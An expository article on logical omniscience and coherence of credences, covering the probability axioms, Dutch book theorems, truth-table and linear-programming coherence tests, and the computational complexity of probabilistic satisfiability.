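# Logical omniscience and probabilistic coherence for bounded reasoners beyond propositional logic

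## Degrees of belief, coherence and logical omniscience

People believe things with different strengths, which the theory of subjective probability represents as numbers. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8 that it will rain. On the usual view, a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. This standard includes logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and having credences that respect every logical relation among claims. No human or machine meets this requirement. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have therefore tried to establish how much of it a bounded reasoner, one with limited time, memory and computing power, could meet, and what should replace the rest.

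In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the theory, illustrated the difficulty with a bet in which someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from principles of arithmetic that the bettor already accepts, so a bettor who complies fully with the theory is already certain of it. A real person could become certain only by computing the digit, and Savage remarked that this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

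People instead spread their confidence over the possible answers. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers digit number 10¹⁰⁰, far beyond any digit yet computed, and reports a credence of about 1/10 in each possible value. These ten credences add up to 1, as they should. But arithmetic implies one of the ten claims and contradicts the other nine, so the theory requires anyone who is certain of arithmetic to assign credence 1 to that claim and 0 to the rest.

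### The axioms and what follows from them

Let c(A) be the credence in a sentence A. A rule c that gives a credence to every sentence of a language is a credence function, and it is coherent if it obeys three axioms:

1. c(A) is always a number from 0 to 1.
2. If A is a logical truth, c(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, add a clause about logical consequence and note that their list is slightly redundant. The clause follows from these three axioms, as does the rest of logical omniscience.

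A tautology such as "it will rain or it will not" gets credence 1 by axiom 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains why any version of the theory has this result. A person divides a total credence of 1 among all the possibilities, and their credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A claim true in all of them therefore has credence 1.

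Since "A or not-A" is a tautology and its two halves cannot both be true, c(A) + c(not-A) = 1. Now suppose that A entails B, so that B is true whenever A is. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, and axiom 3 gives

c(A or not-B) = c(A) + c(not-B) = c(A) + 1 − c(B).

No credence exceeds 1, so c(A) ≤ c(B), which means a consequence gets at least the credence of its premise. If A and B are equivalent, each entails the other, so the inequality holds in both directions and c(A) = c(B).

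Axiom 3 covers two sentences at a time, and applying it repeatedly covers any finite number. Many mathematicians extend it to infinitely many. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory, objected to this extension with the example of a fair lottery that has one ticket for every natural number. Each ticket must get credence 0, so the extended axiom gives credence 0 to some ticket winning, even though one is certain to win. The finite axiom is the natural starting point for credences in sentences, because a sentence of ordinary logic is finite and cannot join infinitely many others with "or".

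Early users of the theory had little reason to worry about omniscience. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the kind of problem they worked on: two hypotheses about the bias of a coin, and evidence from twenty tosses. Anyone who understands the setup sees at once that heads on the first two tosses entails heads on the first. The trouble starts when the logical relations are harder to see. Pettigrew's example is a student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's Law,

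((p → q) → p) → p,

where the arrow means "if … then". The student understands the formula perfectly well. It comes out true in all four rows of its table, so the axioms require credence 1 before the student has written anything down. Yet a student who starts out unsure, and grows more confident with each finished row, hardly seems irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists logical omniscience beside two other idealizations: credences that are exact to infinitely many digits, and credences that sum to precisely 1. Tolerating small errors would ease both of those, but it would not help the student, because a credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law is not an inaccurate measurement of 1. A defender of the theory also can't easily drop omniscience and keep the rest, because the best-known argument for the axioms supports all of them at once. According to this argument, anyone who breaks the axioms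 is open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own credences but together lose whatever happens.

### Coherence for a finite list of sentences

A credence function covers all of the infinitely many sentences of a language. Real reasoners have credences in only finitely many sentences, and may have credences in two sentences without having one in their conjunction. De Finetti and others therefore weakened the coherence requirement to what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the extensibility version. A credence assignment, meaning credences in finitely many sentences, is coherent if some coherent credence function extends it by agreeing with it on all of those sentences.

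An assignment can fail this test without visibly breaking any axiom. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B". Each number is between 0 and 1, and the conjunction gets less than either of its parts. But any coherent function that agreed with these three credences would have to assign "A or B" 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is more than 1. No such function exists, so the assignment is incoherent, even though the agent has no opinion about "A or B".

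The general limits go back to George Boole, and Maurice Fréchet stated them exactly in 1935. With credence x in A and y in B, the credence in "A and B" can be anything from max(0, x + y − 1) to min(x, y). In the example, that is from 0.3 to 0.6. So the credences in the parts usually do not fix the credence in the whole, and Hosni and Landes give a short argument that no formula could compute it from them. Let A have credence 1/2, so that not-A has 1/2 too. Then "A and A" must get 1/2 and "A and not-A" must get 0, although the parts have credence 1/2 in both. The numbers alone are therefore not enough to judge whether an assignment is coherent; one also has to know how the sentences are logically related.

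The weaker requirement allows gaps, so nobody has to hold an opinion on every tautology, but it does not remove the demand for omniscience. If someone has a credence in only one sentence, coherence requires that credence to be 1 if the sentence is a tautology and 0 if it is a contradiction, and allows any number from 0 to 1 otherwise. Someone who gives Peirce's Law 0.6 and has no other opinions is therefore incoherent, and recognizing this requires finding out that Peirce's Law is a tautology.

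Fréchet's limits also explain why coherence requires Savage's bettor to be certain of a digit of π. The digit's value follows from axioms of arithmetic, not from logic alone, and any proof uses finitely many of them. If x and y are both 1, the lower limit x + y − 1 is also 1, so a person who is certain of each axiom must be certain of their conjunction, and hence of the digit.

### A different question: is knowledge closed under deduction?

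Epistemologists have argued for decades over a similar-sounding principle. In its simplest form, as set out in Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, whoever knows P also knows everything that P implies. That would be logical omniscience for knowledge, and it fails because people overlook implications. The principle in dispute is narrower and covers only inferences a person has already made. Under it, someone who knows P and believes Q *because* P implies Q also knows Q.

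Fred Dretske denied that someone who knows something always knows what it implies. A visitor at a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule disguised as a zebra. But the visitor has done nothing to rule out a disguise, so Dretske concluded that the visitor does not know that the animal is not a disguised mule. Holliday (2014), in *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, points out that this objection does not depend on a failure to draw inferences, since Dretske meant it to apply even to "ideally astute logicians", who believe every consequence of what they believe. The problem of logical omniscience concerns reasoners who do not believe all of those consequences.

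A person could agree with Dretske about knowledge and still accept the probability axioms. The axioms require only that the visitor be at least as confident that the animal is not a disguised mule as that it is a zebra. When a conclusion rests on many uncertain premises, the axioms are also weaker than a closure principle on which knowing each premise brings knowledge of the conclusion. A hundred premises with credence 0.99 each can have a conjunction with credence 0, so coherence sets no minimum credence for a conclusion that needs all hundred.

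### Why credences attach to sentences

Probability theorists usually assign credences to sets of possibilities. The proposition that it will rain, for example, is the set of possible situations in which it rains. Peirce's Law and "p or not-p" are then the same proposition, the set of all possibilities, so nobody can have credence 0.6 in one and 1 in the other.

The standard logic of knowledge has the same feature. As Berto, Hawke and Özgün describe, it represents what a person knows as a set of possible worlds and counts a sentence as known if it is true at every world in the set. Every logical truth then counts as known. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* adds that this holds however long the tautology is, and however little memory or time the person has for reasoning. Such a model cannot describe Savage's bettor, let alone be used to judge whether the bettor is rational. If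 credences attach to sentences, equivalent sentences are separate objects, so a reasoner can give them different credences. Incoherence is then possible, and checking for it is a definite task that a computer can attempt, because a sentence is a finite string of symbols.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, cautions that some apparent ignorance of necessary truths is only ignorance of words. A person out walking in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. This person is missing a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Formal languages largely avoid the confusion, since their rules fix what each sentence means, and Pettigrew's student knew those rules. Schwarz also warns that a model should not assume people store information as sentences. This warning is harder to set aside, but attaching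 credences to sentences need not involve that assumption. It is enough that the reasoner, however it stores information, can give a degree of confidence when someone presents a sentence as a question or a bet.

### Three languages

How hard it is to be coherent depends on what the sentences can express. Propositional logic builds sentences such as Peirce's Law from letters like p and q, using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Each row of a truth table assigns true or false to every letter. A tautology is true in every row, and a satisfiable sentence is true in at least one.

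First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", along with symbols for objects, properties and relations. It can express sentences such as "if there is someone whom everyone admires, then everyone admires someone". Instead of the rows of a truth table, it uses structures, each consisting of a collection of objects and an interpretation of the symbols. A first-order sentence is valid if it is true in every structure, as the example is, and satisfiable if it is true in at least one. There are infinitely many structures, many of them infinite themselves, so nobody can check them all one by one.

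Arithmetical sentences are first-order sentences about the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, a structure logicians call the standard model. "For every number there is a larger prime" is true but not valid, because a different interpretation of its symbols would make it false. A coherence requirement for arithmetic must therefore specify which truths a reasoner has to be certain of. It could cover only the valid sentences, in which case a credence of 1/10 in a claim about a digit of π is coherent for anyone who doubts the axioms of arithmetic. It could also cover whatever follows from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Or it could cover every true arithmetical sentence, which goes well beyond what follows from PA.

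Two terms from the theory of computation describe how far a program can meet such requirements. A yes-or-no question about sentences is *decidable* if some program answers it correctly for every sentence in finite time. A set of sentences is *computably enumerable* if some program can list its members, so that each one eventually appears. This is weaker than decidability because the program may never report that a given sentence is missing from the list. Both terms apply to whole families of questions, since for any single sentence either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is right, though perhaps nobody knows which.

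### Hacking's three cases

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He distinguished three ways a person can fail to know a logical fact, which need different answers.

Sometimes a person knows a method for answering a question, but using it would take too much effort. In Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π, the question is decidable and the procedures are in textbooks, so the only obstacle is the effort of computing the digit. It is sensible to weigh that effort against the stakes of the bet, but the theory has no way to account for the effort of thinking.

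Sometimes no known procedure is sure to settle a mathematical question, however much computation is available. A mathematician betting on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, four years before Andrew Wiles completed the proof, was in this position. Advice on how much to compute would have been of little use, because the mathematician needed guidance on what credence to hold in the meantime, with only partial results and the record of similar conjectures to go on.

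Sometimes no method is possible. Hacking's example is theoremhood in the predicate calculus (an older name for first-order logic), which is the question of whether a given sentence has a proof. The theorems are exactly the valid sentences, and they are computably enumerable, so a search will eventually find a proof of any sentence that has one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the question is not decidable. Someone who has searched for a year without success may be a day away from a proof or may be looking for one that does not exist, and no general procedure can distinguish the two cases. Extra time and money do not help as they would with π. Either certainty of all valid sentences is an ideal that no procedure reaches, or the axioms have to refer to something weaker than logical truth. Hacking chose to rewrite the axioms around what the person has so far worked out.

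## How a truth table tests credences for coherence

In propositional logic, each connective is a rule for calculating the truth value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" when at least one is. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Each row of a truth table assigns values to the letters, and these rules then determine the value of every sentence built from them. A sentence's value depends only on the letters it contains. There are finitely many of these, and n letters give 2ⁿ rows, so a program can check every row in finite time. The sentence is a tautology if no row makes it false.

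Peirce's Law, the formula Pettigrew's student had to assess, takes four rows:

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | ((p → q) → p) → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

A table with several sentences side by side also shows their logical relations. A entails B if no row makes A true and B false, and the two are incompatible if no row makes both true.

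### From rows to credences

The axioms of probability use only the notions of logical truth and incompatibility. A truth table can check both, as well as coherence, because a coherent credence function amounts to a way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the table's rows.

To see why, describe each row by a conjunction that is true only in that row. For the letters A and B, these conjunctions are "A and B", "A and not-B", "not-A and B" and "not-A and not-B". George Boole called them constituents (Mundici, 2021, *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*). Exactly one constituent is true, so a coherent function must give them credences that sum to 1. Any other sentence that is true in at least one row is equivalent to the constituents for the rows where it is true, joined by "or". Constituents exclude one another, so by axiom 3 the credence in the sentence equals the sum of the credences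 in those constituents. A contradiction is true in no row and gets 0.

Conversely, any weights on the rows that are at least 0 and sum to 1 give coherent credences, where the credence in each sentence is the total weight of the rows where it is true. Every credence is then between 0 and 1, and a tautology has credence 1 because it is true in every row. Two incompatible sentences are never true in the same row, so the credence in their disjunction is the sum of their credences. We can extend these credences to the whole language by treating every letter outside the table as false.

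An assignment of credences to finitely many sentences is therefore coherent exactly when some weights reproduce it. The test looks for such weights:

1. List the rows for all the letters that occur in the sentences.
2. Give each row an unknown weight, which must be at least 0.
3. Require the weights to sum to 1.
4. For each sentence, require the weights of its true rows to sum to the credence in it.
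5. Find out whether any weights meet all these requirements.

The requirements are linear equations and inequalities, so the last step is a linear programming problem. Standard methods always finish, either by finding suitable weights or by proving that there are none, and they can do the arithmetic exactly if the credences are fractions. Each new letter doubles the number of rows, so the test becomes impractical when there are many letters, even though it would eventually finish.

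In *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), Boole defined the object of probability theory as finding the probability of one event from the probabilities of others connected with it. He investigated the general conditions of a method proposed in that book in *On the Theory of Probabilities* (1862). Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, observes that a first step towards Boole's object is deciding whether the given probabilities are consistent at all. Several people rediscovered this problem independently before Nilsson (1986) presented it to computer scientists in *Probabilistic Logic*. Nilsson was looking for a sounder basis for expert systems, programs that reason from rules and probabilities supplied by specialists, because many of these systems handled uncertainty by improvised methods.

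Nilsson writes the test as a single matrix equation, Π = VP. Each column of V is a combination of truth values that the listed sentences can jointly have, P holds the weights of those combinations, and Π holds the credences. Truth-table rows that agree on every listed sentence share one column, because the credences depend only on their combined weight.

### Two small assignments

Swap A and B in the earlier example of an incoherent assignment, so that A has credence 0.6, B has 0.7 and "A and B" still has 0.2. Call the weights of the four rows w₁ (both true), w₂ (only A true), w₃ (only B true) and w₄ (neither true). The test requires

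w₁ + w₂ = 0.6, w₁ + w₃ = 0.7, w₁ = 0.2, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1.

The first three equations give w₂ = 0.4 and w₃ = 0.5. The first three weights sum to 1.1, so w₄ would have to be −0.1. No weight can be negative, so the assignment is incoherent.

Bets expose the same fault. Let a ticket on a sentence pay 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A person with credence 0.6 in A regards 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket on A, whether buying or selling. At these prices the person buys tickets on A and B and sells one on "A and B", with the following gains and losses:

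| Row | A, bought at 0.6 | B, bought at 0.7 | "A and B", sold at 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| only A true | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| only B true | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| neither true | −0.6 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

Each ticket changes hands at the person's own fair price, and together the three lose at least 0.1 in every row.

Raising the credence in the conjunction to 0.4 makes the assignment coherent, because the weights become 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and none is negative. The same three bets now gain 0.1 in each of the first three rows and lose 0.9 in the last, which has weight 0.1, so their weighted average gain is zero.

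The test can also show what some credences imply about a further sentence. Let A have credence 0.9 and "if A then B" also 0.9. The conditional is false only in the second row, so w₂ = 0.1, and since w₁ + w₂ = 0.9, w₁ = 0.8. The remaining 0.1 can go to w₃ and w₄ in any proportion. B is true in the first and third rows, so its credence is 0.8 + w₃, which can be anything from 0.8 to 0.9. Nilsson gives the general rule:

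c(A) + c(if A then B) − 1 ≤ c(B) ≤ c(if A then B).

When both premises have credence 1, the two limits meet at 1 and the rule becomes the ordinary inference from A and "if A then B" to B. When the premises are less certain, coherence allows a range of credences for B. Nilsson also considers choosing the weights with the highest entropy, which splits the undecided 0.1 evenly between its two rows and gives B a credence of 0.85. Maximizing entropy is an additional principle, since every value in the range is coherent.

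Bruno de Finetti proved that if an assignment is coherent, the credences it allows in any further sentence form an interval that includes its endpoints, which may be the same number. He called this the fundamental theorem of probability. Mundici's proof uses the fact that the permissible weights form a connected region, over which the credence in the new sentence varies continuously. One can find the endpoints by solving the linear program twice, once for the smallest credence and once for the largest.

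The "if … then" of truth tables is true whenever its first part is false, so it poorly matches many everyday conditionals. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence*, instead use "B given A", which has three possible values: true if A and B are both true, false if A is true and B is false, and void if A is false, in which case nobody wins or loses the bet. Credence 0.9 in A and 0.9 in B given A require credence 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in "A and B", so the credence in B must lie between 0.81 and 0.91. Testing these conditional credences for coherence again means solving a linear system. The system places no constraint on credences whose conditions get weight 0, so Gilio and Sanfilippo's procedure collects any whose conditions get weight 0 in every solution and tests them again by themselves.

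### Why a failed test always yields a Dutch book

De Finetti proved in 1931 that the result for A, B and "A and B" holds in general. *A finite assignment is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it*, meaning no combination of bets at the assigned prices that loses in every row. Philosophers disagree about whether a Dutch book shows irrationality, but the theorem is purely mathematical and doesn't depend on the answer.

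An assignment that passes the test admits no Dutch book. Averaged over the rows with the weights from the test, a ticket pays the total weight of the rows where its sentence is true. This equals its price, so the average gain from buying or selling the ticket is 0, as is the average gain from any combination of purchases and sales. A Dutch book would lose money in every row, so its average gain would have to be negative, which is impossible.

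The other half is that if the weights do not exist, there are bets that guarantee a loss. The proof uses a grid with a line for each row of the truth table and a column for each sentence. Each cell holds the gain from buying one ticket on that sentence if that row is the actual one. With credence c, the gain is 1 − c if the sentence is true in that row and −c if it is false. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes, one per column and negative for sales, that makes the total on every line negative. Credences pass the coherence test if there are weights, one per line, that are at least 0, add up to 1, and make the weighted sum of every column 0. By Gordan's theorem, a basic result of linear duality, any grid of numbers has either stakes that make every line's total negative or weights that are at least 0, not all 0, and make every column's weighted sum 0, but never both. Dividing such weights by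 their sum makes them add up to 1 and keeps the column sums at 0. So if the credences fail the test, a Dutch book must exist. Mundici proves de Finetti's theorem in this way.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) uses de Finetti's geometric approach to show where the stakes come from. An assignment of credences to three sentences is a point in space, with the credences as its coordinates. Each row of the truth table is also a point, with 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. For A, B and "A and B", the four rows are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The coherent assignments are the weighted averages of these points, and they fill the solid whose corners are the four points.

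An incoherent assignment c lies outside the solid. Let c\* be the point of the solid nearest to c, and take the differences c − c\* as stakes. For any row v, the angle at c\* between the direction of c and the direction of v is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from c\* towards v would stay inside the solid and come closer to c, which is impossible because c\* is already the nearest point. In terms of coordinates, (c − c\*)·(v − c\*) ≤ 0, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The total gain from the bets in row v is then

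(c − c\*)·(v − c) = (c − c\*)·(v − c\*) − |c − c\*|² ≤ −|c − c\*|².

So the bets lose at least the square of the distance from c to the nearest coherent assignment, whichever row is actual. The same calculation works for any number of sentences.

The nearest coherent point to the incoherent assignment (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) is (17/30, 20/30, 7/30). Subtracting this point from the assignment gives 1/30, 1/30 and −1/30. Multiplying these differences by 30 gives the bets in the table above: buy one ticket on A, buy one on B, and sell one on "A and B". Moving to the nearest point is also a natural way to repair the assignment. Nilsson suggested this kind of repair for expert systems whose specialists had supplied inconsistent probabilities, perhaps adjusting the probabilities of some sentences more than others.

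A Dutch book can be much harder to spot than this one. In an example of Finger's, a doctor supposes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes, and data on patients show each gene in 60 per cent of them. The doctor is therefore certain of three sentences, "gene 1 or gene 2", "gene 1 or gene 3" and "gene 2 or gene 3", and has a credence of 0.6 in each gene. These six credences are incoherent because if every patient has at least two of the genes, the average number per patient must be at least 2, but the data put it at 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Any five of the six credences are coherent, so checking the sentences a few at a time would not reveal the problem. To make a Dutch book using all six, the doctor buys a ticket on each "or" sentence for 1 and sells a ticket on each gene for 0.6. The doctor then loses 0.2 if the patient has one or two of the genes and 1.2 if the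 patient has none or all three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman with independently proving in 1955 that coherent credences are safe from Dutch books. But Mundici finds both this result and the other half of the theorem in de Finetti's 1931 paper.

The encyclopedia also points out that the theorem depends on which losses count as certain. "If b has F, then something has F" is true in every possible case, so anyone who sells a ticket on it for 0.5 is sure to lose. But a truth table treats "b has F" and "something has F" as two unrelated letters. It therefore includes a row where the first is true and the second is false, so a credence of 0.5 passes the test.

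Background knowledge, by contrast, removes rows. Mundici's example uses the sentences "Brazil wins", "Spain wins" and "France wins", about the same football tournament. A table for three letters has eight rows, but a tournament has at most one winner, which leaves four. A credence of 0.4 in each sentence passes the test with eight rows but fails it with four, because the credences sum to 1.2 and credences in mutually exclusive sentences can't sum to more than 1. Coherence therefore depends on the possibilities under consideration as well as on the credences.

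### Credences in infinitely many sentences

The truth-table test can determine whether any given finite assignment of credences is coherent. But a program can define credences for the whole language by returning a fraction for any sentence in the letters p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. No test can decide, for every such program, whether its credences are coherent.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. For any program H, we can build a second program that assigns credences. Given a sentence n symbols long, the second program runs H for n steps. If H has stopped by then, the credence is 0. Otherwise, the credence is the fraction of rows in the sentence's truth table where the sentence is true.

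The second program always gives an answer, because n steps and a truth table both take finite time. If H never stops, each sentence's credence is the fraction of rows where the sentence is true, and these credences are coherent because they result from giving all rows equal weight. If H stops after k steps, every sentence of k or more symbols gets credence 0. Some of those sentences are tautologies, since repeatedly joining "p₁ or not-p₁" to itself with "and" produces arbitrarily long tautologies, and a tautology with credence 0 breaks axiom 2. The credences are therefore coherent exactly when H never stops. A program that could decide coherence in every case would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

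Incoherence is easier to establish than coherence. Each axiom concerns at most three sentences (A, B and "A or B"), so an incoherent function breaks an axiom within some finite set of sentences. Mundici states the corresponding result, that a function is coherent exactly when every finite part of it is. A checker can run the truth-table test on longer and longer lists of sentences, and if the function is incoherent, some list will eventually fail. If the function is coherent, the checker will run forever without finding a failure, and no finite number of passed tests will establish coherence.

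Some credence functions can be proved coherent without such a search. The simplest treats each letter as an independent toss of a fair coin. Its credence in a sentence is the fraction of truth-table rows where the sentence is true: 1/2 for p₁, 1/4 for "p₁ and p₂", 3/4 for "if p₁ then p₂" and 1 for Peirce's Law. Adding an unused letter to the table doubles both the number of rows and the number of true ones, so the fraction does not depend on the choice of table. A short program can compute this function, which assigns credence 1 to every tautology in an infinite language. Logical omniscience about propositional logic is therefore computable, though the computation may be slow.

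The fair-coin function is a poor guide to anything else, because evidence about some letters never changes its credences in others. Even given that p₁ to p₁₀₀ are all true, its credence in p₁₀₁ is still 1/2. Another coherent function treats all the letters as tosses of one coin, which is equally likely to have a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of landing "true". The credence in p₁ is again 1/2, but if p₁ turns out true, the credence in p₂ rises to 5/8. This function is also computable, and it is coherent because any average of coherent functions is coherent.

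A reasoner can also use a program to extend a coherent finite assignment to the whole language. If the credences are fractions, the linear program has a solution in fractions, and the reasoner can keep those weights for the letters already in use while treating every new letter as a fair coin. In the repaired example, with 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for "A and B", a new letter p gets 0.5 and "A and p" gets 0.3. The reasoner can instead assign credences one sentence at a time, in any order, by computing the interval of permissible values for each sentence and choosing one. De Finetti's interval theorem guarantees that a coherent assignment always leaves at least one permissible credence for the next sentence, so the reasoner never has to revise an earlier answer.

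## Why the truth-table test is too costly in general

A truth table for thirty letters has about a billion rows, which a computer can still check. For three hundred letters it has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a machine that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish a table for 138 logically independent beliefs, and most people have many more beliefs than that.

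This rules out the table, but a faster method might give the same answer. For example, a schoolchild can multiply two 100-digit numbers without adding one to itself 10¹⁰⁰ times. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem needs as its instances get longer, whatever the method.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of length n, the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. Checking whether a sentence is true in one row is in P, because a program only has to apply the rule for each connective once. Going through every row takes exponential time. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that this standard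 is crude, since a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But such cases are rare, and whether a method counts as polynomial hardly depends on the type of computer or how the input is written.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check, even if it took a long time to find. Satisfiability is also in NP, and its certificate is a truth-table row in which the sentence is true.

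Tautology testing is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. One truth-table row where a sentence is false proves that it is not a tautology. Nobody has found similarly short proofs for every tautology.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. The proof starts with any problem in NP and the program that checks its certificates. It assigns a letter to each bit of the program's memory at each step, including the bits of the unknown certificate. It then uses these letters to build one long sentence stating that each step follows from the one before and that the program finally accepts. The sentence is satisfiable exactly when a certificate exists, and it is only polynomially longer than the original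 question. Since a sentence is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, tautology testing is coNP-complete. Deciding whether coherence requires credence 1 in a sentence is therefore as hard as any problem in coNP.

### Short evidence of coherence

Testing whether a whole credence assignment is coherent is at least as hard as satisfiability. Morales-Luna (2018), in *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability*, considers someone who gives credence 1 to every sentence on a list. Any row with positive weight must make all of those sentences true, so the assignment is coherent exactly when the list is satisfiable, meaning that some row makes every sentence true.

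George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem, which computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability, is also in NP and therefore NP-complete. A solution can divide the weight among as many as 2ⁿ rows, which would take exponentially long to write down. Their proof avoids this by using a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, which implies that a coherent assignment to k sentences never needs more than k + 1 rows with positive weight.

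The weights have to satisfy k + 1 equations, one for each sentence and one for the total. If more than k + 1 rows have positive weight, there are more unknowns than equations, so we can raise some weights and lower others while still satisfying every equation. We keep going in the same direction until one of the weights reaches 0, then drop that row and repeat until at most k + 1 rows are left.

For twenty sentences containing 300 distinct sentence letters in total, a certificate needs at most 21 rows, which is 6,300 truth values and 21 weights. A checker evaluates each sentence in each row, adds up the weights of the rows where that sentence is true, and compares the total with the sentence's credence.

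Incoherence is harder to demonstrate than coherence. A Dutch book is also short, with one stake per sentence, but verifying it means confirming that the agent loses in every row of the truth table. Someone who sells a ticket on a 300-letter tautology for 0.6 is certain to lose money, but a bookmaker can know this only by establishing that the sentence is a tautology. Short, checkable evidence would exist for every incoherent assignment only if NP equaled coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

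Finger notes that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete even for some kinds of sentence whose ordinary satisfiability is in P. The standard example is a list of clauses with two letters each, like the doctor's "gene 1 or gene 2". A program can quickly find a truth-table row that makes all the clauses true, if there is one, but no efficient method is known once the credences can lie between 0 and 1.

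The interval of credences that an assignment allows for a further sentence is hard to find even roughly. For a reasoner with no other opinions, the highest coherent credence in a sentence is 1 if the sentence is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Anyone who could always estimate this limit to within 0.4 could therefore decide satisfiability. Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022), in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, prove a similar result about an observer who assigns probabilities to the moves in a game. They also show that a coherence test is enough to find each limit, by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Twenty tests locate a limit to within about a millionth.

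### Searching without writing out the table

Since k + 1 rows are enough, a program can look for suitable rows without listing the others. Many programs for probabilistic satisfiability use a technique called column generation. It works with combinations of truth values for the listed sentences, and at first it allows combinations that are logically impossible. In the version Finger describes, the steps are roughly these:

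1. Sort the sentences from highest credence to lowest. Begin with the combinations where none is true, only the first is true, only the first two are true, and so on. Weights equal to the gaps between successive credences will always reproduce the assignment.
2. Add up the weight on impossible combinations. If it is 0, the assignment is coherent.
3. Otherwise, use the linear program to calculate a price for each sentence and a threshold. A new combination can reduce the impossible weight only if the prices of its true sentences add up to more than the threshold.
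4. Use a SAT solver, a program that tests satisfiability, to look for a row that exceeds the threshold. If there is one, add its combination, recalculate the weights and return to step 2. If there is none, the assignment is incoherent.

The coherent example from the previous section has credence 0.7 in B, 0.6 in A and 0.4 in "A and B". The starting weights are 0.3 on none of the three being true, 0.1 on only B being true, 0.4 on all three being true, and 0.2 on the impossible combination where A and B are true but "A and B" is false. The linear program's dual values are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for "A and B", with a threshold of 0. The solver therefore looks for a row where A is true and "A and B" is false, and finds the one where only A is true. Adding this row lets the program move all the weight off the impossible combination, and it arrives at the same four weights as in the previous section.

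If the credence in "A and B" is 0.2, adding the same row still leaves 0.1 on the impossible combination. The prices are now 1, 1 and −1, the threshold is 1, and no row exceeds it. These prices are the stakes of the earlier Dutch book against this assignment. Whenever the search fails, the final prices give a Dutch book, because the tickets cost more than they can pay in any row.

Column generation avoids writing out the table, but it may take exponentially many rounds. Each round requires solving a satisfiability problem, which may also be hard.

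### Could there be a fast method?

Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. A polynomial-time test for coherence exists if and only if they are. Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which researchers had known to be in NP since the mid-1970s and showed to be in P in 2002.

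Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 29 November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). A few days earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96 per cent confident that they differ. Even a proof that they are equal might not provide a method fast enough to use.

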